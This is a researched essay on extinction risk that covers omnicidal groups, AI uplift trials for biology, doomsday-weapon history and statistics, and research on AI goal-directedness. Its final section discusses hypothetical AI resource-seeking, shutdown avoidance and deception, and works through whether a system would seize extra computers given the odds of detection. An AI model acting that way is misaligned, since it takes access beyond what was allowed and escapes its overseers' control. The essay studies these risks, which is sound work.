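RISE was a tiny environmentalist group in Chicago led by two students. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, it meant to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small number of enlightened revolutionaries. Police arrested the two leaders in January 1972, after recruits informed on them.

The RISE arrests fit the argument about accomplices much better than Aum's history does. RISE's founders needed help, and in looking for it they revealed themselves to people who did not share their aim. They also lacked the ordinary activities in which Aum, a religion with thousands of members, could hide a conspiracy.

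Like Aum, RISE planned for its own members to survive. Kallenborn and Ackerman observe that a group with this aim would avoid anything that left the Earth uninhabitable, so knowing its motive helps to predict what it would try. However, RISE had far fewer than the few thousand people Vermeer thought enough to revive humanity, so the species might have died out even if the plan had worked exactly as the founders intended.

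The Gaia Liberation Front comes closest to wanting human extinction in the strict sense. In its manifesto, the group called humankind an "alien species", a "virus" and a "cancer", and argued that the planet had to be rid of all humans, with no exception for a chosen few. But Kallenborn and Ackerman report only the manifesto, and no attack or attempt to prepare one.

It is also hard to know how seriously to take the manifesto. Its subtitle is *A Modest Proposal*, the title of Jonathan Swift's 1729 satire, in which the narrator recommends that the Irish poor sell their babies as food. The Church of Euthanasia, an American group known for provocative stunts, hosts the text on its website. The writers may have meant every word, or may have wanted to shock people into thinking about the environment.

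The same doubt applies to much of the published evidence of omnicidal intent. In 1989 the *Earth First! Journal* printed an appeal, signed only "Gula", for scientific help in eliminating the human species. Publishing such a wish takes almost no effort, and an author who never expects to have the means need not decide whether to act on it. An analyst who counted manifestos would probably overestimate how many people would press a doomsday button, although anyone serious about it would have good reason not to publish.

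The three groups lacked the means in different ways. Aum had money and trained people, but its ambitions still far exceeded its capability. RISE fell apart at the recruiting stage. The Gaia Liberation Front is not known to have tried. Aum was the most capable of the three, but it did not want everyone dead, so its case does not show what happens when someone who does want that obtains the means.

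### A trial with 153 novices

Kallenborn and Ackerman judged that causing extinction would, for the foreseeable future, take far more expertise and resources than a typical terrorist organisation has, even with state support. They named artificial intelligence as one advance that might reduce these requirements. Researchers call the ability that a tool adds to its user's own "uplift". An AI model that provided enough uplift could do the work of some of the accomplices whom a lone omnicidal person cannot find.

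The largest public test of uplift in a biology laboratory is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that together represented skills needed in advanced virology.

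The researchers gave 76 participants access to the ordinary internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests. All participants received goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions for the tasks, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

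The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference of one person is no evidence that AI made the participants perform worse. The full results also showed no statistically significant difference on any individual task.

The participants with AI tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI reached the step. After the trial, they pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74, a moderate handicap, to 2.62, a substantial advantage.

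That range is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers designed the trial expecting 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the central tasks. With the success rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect from the models of the time, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

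The participants' experience suggests why the help was limited. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows physical skills better. The AI users' opinion of the models fell during the trial, while the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. Heavier AI use did not predict success on the one task where the researchers could test this. A novice may not know which questions to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

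The trial was easier than a real attempt in some respects. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and separated the tasks, so even a participant who completed all five would have been very far from able to endanger humanity. It may have been harder in other respects, because participants could study only during the sessions and had just four hours of training in using AI. They were also paid volunteers, and a fanatic might have persisted for years.

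The result is even weaker evidence now because the participants mostly used models available in June 2025, and developers have since released several stronger generations. Hong and colleagues warned against using their findings as a worst-case estimate. Nobody has published a comparable trial with the models of late 2026, so the best recent evidence comes from the developers.

### Anthropic's judgments in 2026

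Anthropic sorts the chemical and biological risk of its Claude models into two levels. A CB-1 model could give significant help with known weapons, while CB-2 concerns novel ones. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment, explains that a CB-2 model could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would otherwise need.

In June 2026 Anthropic placed its Mythos 5 model at CB-1 but called the decision not to place it at CB-2 "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Of the three groups above, only Aum Shinrikyo had enough money and trained people to count as well-resourced.

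On 1 September, Anthropic classified the next version the same way in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It judged that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities and, with some uncertainty, that it did not have CB-2 capabilities. MCNAIR noted how much this judgment depended on labour-intensive tests with human participants, and called for third-party tests.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes some of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams of experts used the model on two research problems, and 27 of the 32 participants said that without it they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier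 Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important.

Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but was not convinced that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Anthropic had not said what score would have put the model over the threshold, so outsiders could not tell how close it came.

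These results are difficult to compare with the 2025 trial, because Hong and colleagues studied novices doing hands-on work, while Anthropic's teams were experts working on plans and analysis. Experts can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question, so they probably gain more from the same model. If so, AI has so far helped people who already had much of the necessary capability more than it has helped isolated misanthropes. That is somewhat reassuring, because scientists with secure careers seem unlikely to want to end civilisation, although Aum did recruit a few.

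The classifications also describe the model's unrestricted capabilities, which most users never see. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards. Organisations doing biomedical research must apply for access to Mythos, so Anthropic can consider who they are and what they want it for.

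### Who has been asking

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had stopped several scientists from using Claude for biological research that could have supported weapons development. Leong (2026) writes in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that the users included state-backed research groups. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate, so Leong's headline goes too far.

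Anthropic could see what these people asked for but did not know why they wanted it. The same request might come from a vaccine developer, a government weapons programme or a terrorist. Even if the state-backed groups were seeking biological weapons, governments normally want such weapons to attack or deter an enemy, and expect their own populations to survive. The cases are therefore evidence that capable people may seek dangerous help from AI, but not that any of them wanted to end civilisation.

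AI could also change how many people want to end civilisation. *Beyond Misuse*, an April 2026 article in the counterterrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, criticises researchers for treating AI only as a tool that violent groups might use. It argues that AI is disrupting labour markets and institutions in ways that have historically led to political violence. Most people who turn to violence over a lost job or a distrusted government would want to change society and keep living in it. The more worrying ones would be those who, like Kaczynski, blamed technological civilisation as a whole and wanted to bring it down.

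## What the absence of doomsday weapons can and cannot show

Some states could have built a doomsday weapon, and none did. A simple argument from this history is that a lack of intent must be what keeps the risk of extinction low.

The claim about capability is plausible for building a doomsday weapon but doubtful for causing extinction. Even James Arnold, who took the cobalt bomb seriously, expected some people to survive it, and no government developed the cobalt bomb or the gigaton bomb far enough to learn whether it could kill everyone. If no state has ever been able to kill everyone, that is enough to explain why extinction has not happened, whatever anyone intended.

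Whether anyone has built a doomsday weapon depends on the definition. Ellsberg would count the superpowers' arsenals. Today's arsenals probably could not kill everyone, but that is little comfort when they might kill 5 billion people.

The step from those claims to the conclusion is weaker still, because extinction does not require anyone to intend it. In 1942 Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might conceivably start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. Robert Oppenheimer, who later led Los Alamos, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the first nuclear test confirmed this in 1945. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares that episode with the Castle Bravo test of 1954, which scientists had predicted would yield 6 megatons but which yielded 15. Nobody wanted to harm the world on either occasion, but Bostrom thinks we may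 count ourselves lucky that the physicists made their mistake about Bravo and not about the atmosphere.

Risks of this kind continued after the early tests. FJehn's *Who shapes global risk?* (2026) names powerful institutions such as armed forces, fossil fuel producers and AI companies as the main sources of human-made catastrophic risk. Their leaders probably do not want to ruin the world, but they accept the danger because of profit and competition.

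### Seven explanations

The absence of doomsday weapons has at least seven possible explanations. Perhaps nobody had the means to build one, nobody wanted everyone dead, or nobody saw a use for such a weapon. Moral restraint or treaties may have stopped people who would otherwise have built one. Somebody may have built one in secret. Or the world may have been lucky, meaning that the same people with the same weapons could easily have acted differently.

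The table compares these explanations with the historical cases. Both superpowers did build large nuclear arsenals, so the question in that case is why nobody has used them in a general war. "Open" means the evidence cannot distinguish an explanation from at least one of its rivals.

| Explanation | Cobalt bomb | Gigaton bomb | Kahn's Doomsday Machine | Nuclear arsenals | Aum Shinrikyo, RISE, Gaia Liberation Front |
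|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No means | Weak: perhaps affordable | Open: no prototype tested | Open: nobody tried | Weak: the weapons existed | Strong |
| No wish for extinction | Open | Open | Open | Open | Partial: Aum and RISE wanted survivors |
| No use | Open: few official records | Strong: fallout might cross borders | Strong: provocative and uncontrollable | Open: deterrence may have worked | Weak: they had a purpose |
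| Moral restraint | Open | Partial: officials feared bad publicity more | Partial: one of Kahn's reasons | Open | Partial: recruits informed on RISE |
| Treaties | Weak: the test ban came 13 years after Szilard's warning | Partial: the ban stopped large tests | Weak | Weak: limits came late | Open: controls may have kept materials scarce |
| Secrecy | Open: British files withdrawn | Open: reports censored | Open: the Dead Hand was secret too | Weak: everyone would notice a war | Open: serious plotters would not publish |
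| Luck | Open | Open | Open | Open: scholars disagree | Open |

The absence of doomsday weapons cannot show whether governments lacked the wish to kill everyone or saw no use in it, because either would leave the weapons unbuilt. To tell these explanations apart, a historian would need to find a state that saw a good use for a doomsday weapon and refused it anyway. The nearest comparison is with ordinary arsenals. The superpowers built those without wanting extinction either, so the lack of that wish cannot explain why they built ordinary weapons but not doomsday weapons.

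Moral restraint is hard to find in the archives even where it existed. An official who found the gigaton bomb repugnant might still have argued in a meeting that it had no targets, because colleagues would take that objection more seriously. Conversely, a government that abandoned a weapon for lack of money may later attribute the decision to moral concerns.

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, makes the difficulty exact:

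*new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence on one explanation ÷ its probability on the other)*

States would almost certainly have built no doomsday weapon if they lacked the means, or if they had the means but did not want to use them. The absence of the weapon is therefore almost no help in choosing between these two explanations. The useful evidence is in the surrounding history, such as the Air Staff's objections, Kahn's conversations with officials, and the fate of similar weapons.

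History also has no example of an actor with both the means and the wish, which would be the best test of the argument. Kallenborn and Ackerman found no such actor among the groups they studied.

Even what the groups wanted is uncertain. FJehn cites the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, who interviewed members of Aum Shinrikyo after the subway attack. Juergensmeyer concluded that they expected others to cause a nuclear apocalypse, and hoped to survive it and hold power in Japan. In the usual account, Aum meant to start the war itself. Ordinary members may not have known what their leader, Asahara, planned, so the interviews do not settle what he wanted.

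### How little a clean record proves

If a surgeon has performed an operation 50 times without a death, that record is compatible with a death rate of up to 6 percent. The figure comes from a rule that Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, where they warned doctors against concluding from such a record that an operation is safe. If something has not happened in *n* trials, and *n* is more than 30, the 95 percent upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*.

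The rule follows from the chance that an event of probability *p* will fail to occur in *n* independent trials, which is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Together they have had them for roughly 500 state-years, counting from each state's first test, or from about 1967 for Israel, which has never announced a test. As far as the public knows, none has built a doomsday weapon. By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate of building one is 3/500, or 0.6 percent per state per year.

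At that rate, the nine states would have about a 42 percent chance of building at least one doomsday weapon in the next ten years, and more than a 99 percent chance in the next hundred. The absence of doomsday weapons so far is therefore just as compatible with a world in which somebody is almost certain to build one eventually as with a world in which nobody ever would.

The upper limit is also a poor estimate of the actual rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients to make scans clearer. None of the first 167 patients has a serious reaction. The old agent caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The rule gives an upper limit of 1.8 percent for the new agent, twelve times the old rate, although nothing suggests that the new agent is any worse. If it were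 exactly as risky as the old one, there would still have been a 78 percent chance of seeing no serious reactions.

Winkler and colleagues then assumed that the new agent was probably about as risky as the old one, and estimated the next patient's chance of a reaction at 0.022 percent, about one-eightieth of the limit. When an event has not yet happened, estimates of its probability depend heavily on prior beliefs. Doomsday weapons have no older counterpart for comparison, so someone who thinks governments are basically sane and someone who thinks they are reckless can look at the same 500 state-years and both keep their opinion.

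The rule also assumes independent trials, but these years are not independent. American officials took up the 100-megaton bomb again because the Soviet Union had tested a version of one, so a decision in one country changes the odds in another. A government's reasons for not building a weapon also tend to persist from year to year. If whether a state builds one depends on its lasting character, the sample is nine states, not 500 years. Nine is too few for the rule to be accurate, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 28 percent for the share of nuclear states that would have built a doomsday weapon by now.

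Some years are more relevant than others. Pakistan and North Korea have probably never had the resources for a doomsday weapon, so their restraint shows very little. The two superpowers considered such weapons most seriously from 1950 through 1963. Counting only those 28 state-years (two states over 14 years) gives an upper limit of about 10 percent on the yearly chance that a state builds one.

The record may include none of the years that matter most. No nuclear-armed state has yet been about to lose everything, as the state in Szilard's story was, so there have been no trials, and the rule sets no limit on what such a state might do.

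Estimates of the risk of nuclear war have the same weakness. The engineer Martin Hellman puts the chance that deterrence will fail at roughly 1 percent a year. If that had been the risk every year since the Soviet Union's first test in 1949, the world would have had a 46 percent chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war. The absence of one is therefore little evidence for or against his estimate. According to *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*, assessments of the likelihood rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. With estimates that far apart, nobody can say how much of the Cold War's outcome was luck.

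### What survivors can observe

No human history could include human extinction, because nobody would have survived to record it, but people could find out about a doomsday weapon that somebody built and never used.

If a state built a doomsday weapon in secret, others might not find out quickly. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking of any study that found no harm how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, and how many patients they followed and for how long. The search for secret weapons has not been very thorough. The Dead Hand was in service for more than eight years before the public learned of it. A state would have good reason to announce a doomsday weapon it wanted for deterrence, but not one it wanted for revenge or had not yet decided how to use.

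Still, the lack of any disclosure is some evidence that no state has secretly built a doomsday weapon. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 5 percent chance that some state has built one, and an 80 percent chance that the secret would have come out by now if one had. The lack of disclosure should lower the analyst's 5 percent estimate to about 1 percent.

The record would be much more misleading if states usually used such weapons soon after building them. Most worlds that built one would then have no historians left, and most surviving historians would live in worlds that never built one. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) describes this problem for natural disasters such as supervolcanoes and asteroid impacts. The paper calls the disasters that observers could not have in their past the "anthropic shadow", and argues that their absence from the record makes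 people underestimate the danger.

Their main example supposes that a huge eruption has a 50 percent chance of occurring in a given period, and that humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Picture 1,000 planets like the Earth. Eruptions strike 500 of them and leave survivors on 50. The other 500 planets are unharmed. People are therefore alive on 550 planets, and on only 50 of those, or 1 in 11, do they find an eruption in their past. With *P* as the chance of an eruption and *Q* as the chance of surviving it:

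*share of surviving planets with an eruption = PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)*

The true chance is 5.5 times what the survivors observe. As *Q* approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history justifies no confidence in estimates for events that nobody would survive.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts the arithmetic but thinks the conclusion neglects the 450 dead planets. If eruptions were that common and that deadly, the survivors would probably not be there. Their survival is evidence that eruptions are rare, and Thomas argues that this cancels out the bias, so the observed frequency is a fair guide if the record is long enough.

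A longer history shows how the two effects cancel. Suppose a planet has had one eruption in 11 periods, and its people survived it. If the chance of an eruption was 1 in 2 in each period, the probability of exactly this history is 11 × (1/2)¹¹ × 0.1, or about 0.05 percent. If the chance was 1 in 11, the probability is about 3.9 percent. The history is 72 times as likely with the lower rate, which is also the rate the survivors observe. The 0.1 chance of surviving the eruption multiplies both figures, so the deadliness of eruptions doesn't affect the comparison.

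Thomas also explains why the anthropic shadow seems so convincing. Suppose a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher picked people who had lived to 100. But if the researcher had chosen ten young people at random and all had reached 100, their survival would be good evidence.

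To work out which of these humanity resembles, Thomas imagines a historian on Mars who has watched the Earth from safety. This historian could have seen the Earth die, and would reasonably take its long survival as a sign of low risk. Thomas argues that a historian on Earth who knows the same facts should reach the same estimate, even though only the one on Mars could have observed the Earth's destruction.

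The most disputable part of the argument is what people can infer from their own existence. Some philosophers think that one's existence is evidence about how common disasters are, because fewer disasters mean more people. Thomas prefers to set such puzzles aside and reason about eruptions as one would about coin tosses. This seems right, since otherwise no one could estimate an ordinary risk until philosophers had settled them. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an online essay, takes the same side but calls its conclusion extremely uncertain.

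If Thomas is right, our survival is evidence about extinction risk, but we have much less of it for weapons than for volcanoes. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, so the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 0.0015 percent a year on the risk of extinction from natural causes. For human inventions, the bound is about 4 percent a year, because only 76 years have passed since Szilard's broadcast. Ćirković and colleagues themselves wrote that we can generally learn little about human-made dangers from deep history.

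### The apocalyptic residual

Almost all of this evidence concerns a handful of governments. Bostrom asks what would happen if the power to destroy spread to many more people. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the actors who would destroy civilisation even if they would lose a great deal themselves. They need not hate humanity. The possible motives he lists include ideology, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity.

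The residual matters most in Bostrom's thought experiment about "easy nukes". A nuclear bomb needs materials that are very hard to make, but Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made one at home from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks hundreds of people would each have destroyed at least one city, and civilisation would have collapsed or survived only under extreme surveillance. He counts the death of 15 percent of the world's population as the devastation of civilisation, so even this disaster could fall far short of extinction.

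Some invented numbers show why the spread of capability matters so much. Suppose one actor in ten million would destroy the world if able to, and that *N* actors are able to. If their choices are independent:

*chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)ᴺ*

With ten capable actors, the chance is one in a million. With a million it is about 10 percent, and with ten million it is 63 percent. The chance rises only because there are more capable actors, each no more murderous than before.

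*The map of agents which may create x-risks*, an online essay that builds on Torres's classification, concludes that once dangerous technology has spread widely enough, only the number of people who have it will matter, not their exact motives. The formula does not quite support this, because it multiplies the number of capable actors by the share who would act, so reducing either by a factor of ten has the same effect. In practice, though, a cheap technology could multiply the number of capable people a millionfold, and nobody knows how to make the share who would act a million times smaller.

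Bostrom is pessimistic about even modest attempts to change people's motives. With ten million capable actors, halving the residual would cut the chance of disaster from 63 to 39 percent, a worthwhile reduction. But nobody knows in advance whether a new technology would let one person devastate civilisation or would take thousands. Halving the residual prevents the disaster only if the number of people needed lies between the residual's old size and its new one. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of two covers about 6 percent of a range that spans five powers of ten. This is consistent with Bostrom's estimate that halving the residual would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent.

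The calculation unrealistically assumes that capable actors are a random sample of humanity and that anyone who tries will succeed. Years of scientific training probably screen out some dangerous people, but politics may attract others, and FJehn cites research on sadistic and psychopathic traits in dictators. FJehn also describes Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson's model of biological attacks, in which an attacker has to complete a long series of difficult steps. Weak attackers are far more numerous, but the few powerful ones are more likely to get through every step. Sandberg and Nelson accept that this could change if technology made the steps much easier.

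There is some evidence that a few people may want to kill everyone. In 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. FJehn attributes the attack to efilism, an ideology that opposes birth because living things suffer. The bomber used conventional explosives, and attacking a clinic is very different from trying to kill everyone, but the attack shows that such ideas can move someone to violence.

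Among states, Bostrom worries less about the "apocalyptic residual", the few actors who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves, than about ordinary governments that might attack because they expect to be attacked first. If only one in a million governments belonged to the residual, a world with nine nuclear-armed governments would have little to fear from it.

Nine governments are also far too small a sample for estimating the size of the residual. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it. But even if one actor in a hundred would destroy the world, there would be a 91 percent chance that none of the nine governments would.

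## How goal-directedness in AI differs from human intent

The actors in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual are people, or governments that people run. Most people want to live and want others to live too, which limits how many would press a doomsday button. An AI system need not have either desire. Researchers often describe AI systems by their goal-directedness instead, meaning the degree to which a system uses its capabilities to bring about a particular outcome.

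### Malice, autonomy and competence

A goal-directed system need not be malicious. A chess program is strongly directed at winning, but it has no ill will towards its opponent.

Goal-directedness also differs from autonomy, which means acting without human approval. Kahn's Doomsday Machine would have had complete autonomy once someone switched it on, but hardly any goal-directedness. It would have counted explosions and destroyed the world when the count reached five. If a broken wire had prevented this, the machine would not have tried another way.

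Competence is a separate property, because an actor can try hard and still fail. The founders of RISE wanted to replace humanity with a few enlightened revolutionaries, but some of the helpers they recruited went to the police.

One sign that a system has a goal is that its behaviour changes with circumstances in ways that still produce the same outcome. This sign is unreliable, because a river also flows around most obstacles and still reaches the sea, though nobody thinks it has a goal. So researchers have looked for more exact measures.

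### Predicting a mouse

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to define a numerical measure of goal-directedness.

In one example, a mouse can see a piece of cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80 percent of the time. The method starts with a proposed goal, in this case getting the cheese. It then calculates how a mouse with that goal would behave at every level of success, assuming that its behaviour is otherwise as random as possible. Finally, it takes the level that best predicts the real mouse and compares that prediction with a blind guess.

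The score for a prediction is the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did. For the best prediction, this is:

*0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50*

A blind guess gives each direction a probability of one half and scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score zero.

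A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour depends on the cheese just as much. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a minus sign could mark such cases.

The measure is also zero for any outcome that a system cannot affect, because it counts only the effects of what the system does. Human intent is different, since people can want outcomes they have no means of influencing. The Gaia Liberation Front may sincerely have wanted humanity gone, but if nothing it did affected that outcome, its goal-directedness towards extinction was zero.

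Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of goal-directedness than reaching a hard one. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a grid and reach a target without falling off a cliff. As the researchers enlarged the target, the agent's goal-directedness score for that target fell, because more ways of moving would have reached it. When the researchers instead searched for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent was heading for the nearest squares of the target, a narrower goal that was harder to reach by luck.

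The measure's main weakness is that somebody has to choose which outcomes to consider. Any system that behaves predictably is perfectly directed at performing its own actions, so it is pointless to ask whether a language model is directed at producing the text it produces. If a system has a goal that nobody thinks to test for, its score may be misleadingly low. The calculation may also be impractical for large systems.

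*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) identifies conceptual and technical problems in MacDermott and colleagues' definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Looking for goals inside a model does not avoid the difficulty, because researchers still have to decide what counts as a goal. The paper recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations, including simulations with several interacting agents.

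Critics are right that whether a system's behaviour counts as goal-directed depends on which goal researchers test for. But two researchers who test for the same goal, such as gaining access to more computers, can still do the same calculation and get the same answer. That would measure something less than the system's "true" goals, but it could still help someone decide whether to run the system.

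### Stacking blocks

The mouse's score mixes effort with ability. A clumsy mouse that did its best would score lower than a skilful one, although both were trying equally hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses:

*goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of ability − random result)*

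In one test of goal-directedness, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of up to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Its measurements of the blocks are inaccurate, so it should measure each one several times. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model can measure well enough to average 17 centimetres, but its towers average only 16.2. It has gained 1.2 centimetres over random choice out of a possible 2, so its goal-directedness is 0.6. A model that measured less accurately and could average at most 16.2 would score 1 if it reached that average.

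To find out what a model could do, the researchers tested each skill separately and simulated the result of combining them. In a second task, the model received the block heights and had to work out how to make two towers as nearly equal in height as possible, which required reasoning but no measuring. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers. One action in five failed at random, and the model sometimes received an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined all the skills.

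Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025. Most did not use their full ability, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before moving on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability.

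Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. The models ranked similarly on all four tasks and, except for the Gemini models, on a separate test in which a tower fell and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait of a model. It is also distinct from skill, since GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building when that was its only task but no better than the others when it also had to plan.

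The experiment measured effort only towards the goal in the instructions. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, so a model that stopped measuring early might have been pursuing brevity very effectively. Similarly, an employee who seems lazy may be saving energy for something else. Stacking five blocks is also very different from the work that people now give to AI agents, and the models tested are several generations old.

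*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to avoid part of this problem by examining models' internal representations as well as their behaviour. Its premise is that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems become more capable. A system with the wrong goal might be helpful only because that currently serves its goal.

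A language model can also get a new goal with each instruction, and thousands of copies can pursue different goals at once. Intelligence analysts can assume that a government's aims last from one day to the next, but with a language model they would have to study both the goals people give it and the tendencies it shows across all of them.

### Harm as a by-product

Torres and ÓhÉigeartaigh both thought that an AI might destroy humanity without being hostile to people. The argument is that capable AI systems will pursue goals, and that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and impossible for a system to pursue once it has been switched off. These systems will therefore tend to seek resources and try to stay in operation. People may be in the way, because they use the same resources and can switch the systems off. Similarly, the superpowers accepted a danger to billions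 of people by keeping their arsenals for deterrence.

Researchers call aims such as gaining resources "convergent instrumental subgoals", because systems with very different final goals would converge on them. Everitt and colleagues list deception and power-seeking among the behaviours predicted by threat models based on this idea. They add that a system would need excessive goal-directedness to use unsafe means for a long-term goal. Many ethical rules limit how people pursue their goals, such as by allowing them to make money but not through fraud. A model that always used its full abilities would be better at building towers, but it might also be less safe.

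MacDermott and colleagues proved a result that gives the argument limited support. If a system can affect next week's outcome only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must be at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome. A step towards a goal can therefore look exactly like a goal. But the proof does not show that the step will involve power or survival.

Whether it pays to seize resources depends on the alternatives. Suppose a system is directed only at finishing a task, and has a 95 percent chance of doing so by permitted means. Taking over extra computers would raise that to 99 percent, but there is a 10 percent chance that somebody would notice and stop it:

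*0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89*

Even a completely single-minded system would do better to follow the rules, unless its task is impossible by permitted means. In that case, obeying gives it no chance of success, so any forbidden method that might work is an improvement. The premise about resources is therefore too broad as a claim about all goals, and is strongest for systems that are failing.

The premise that an AI system would come into conflict with people depends more than the others on the scale of the system's goal. A system whose goal is to build a tower of blocks has no use for the world's farmland. Conflict with all of humanity becomes likely only if the goal is enormous or has no natural end, or if people try to stop the system and it resists. For now, people are also useful to AI systems because they supply electricity and repair computers.

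### Steady pursuit or a hot mess

The premise that capable systems pursue goals sounds the safest of the three, but some researchers doubt that it describes how AI fails. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a model that does something unintended is steadily pursuing the wrong goal or just behaving inconsistently. They gave models the same task many times and split the errors into two parts:

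*error = bias² + variance*

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, and variance is the inconsistent part. A model that picks the same wrong answer every time has high bias, while one that picks a different wrong answer each time has high variance. The researchers defined error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It runs from 0, when every mistake is the same, to 1, when the mistakes have no pattern.

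Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent, although about as accurate, so the pattern can't be explained only by harder questions taking longer.

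The results for larger models were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their aim improved faster than their ability to stay on course.

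Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures might look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. Their theoretical reason is that a language model is not built to optimise anything, and only a tiny fraction of the ways it could behave amount to pursuing one fixed goal. Developers have to train it to pursue such a goal, and it isn't obvious that this would be easier than training it to behave well.

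However, incoherence here is the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency, or variance, so it can rise while the model becomes more reliable. Suppose one model has a total error of 10, with 6 from bias and 4 from variance. Its incoherence is 0.4. A better model has a total error of 4, with 1 from bias and 3 from variance. Its incoherence is 0.75, although it has less error of both kinds.

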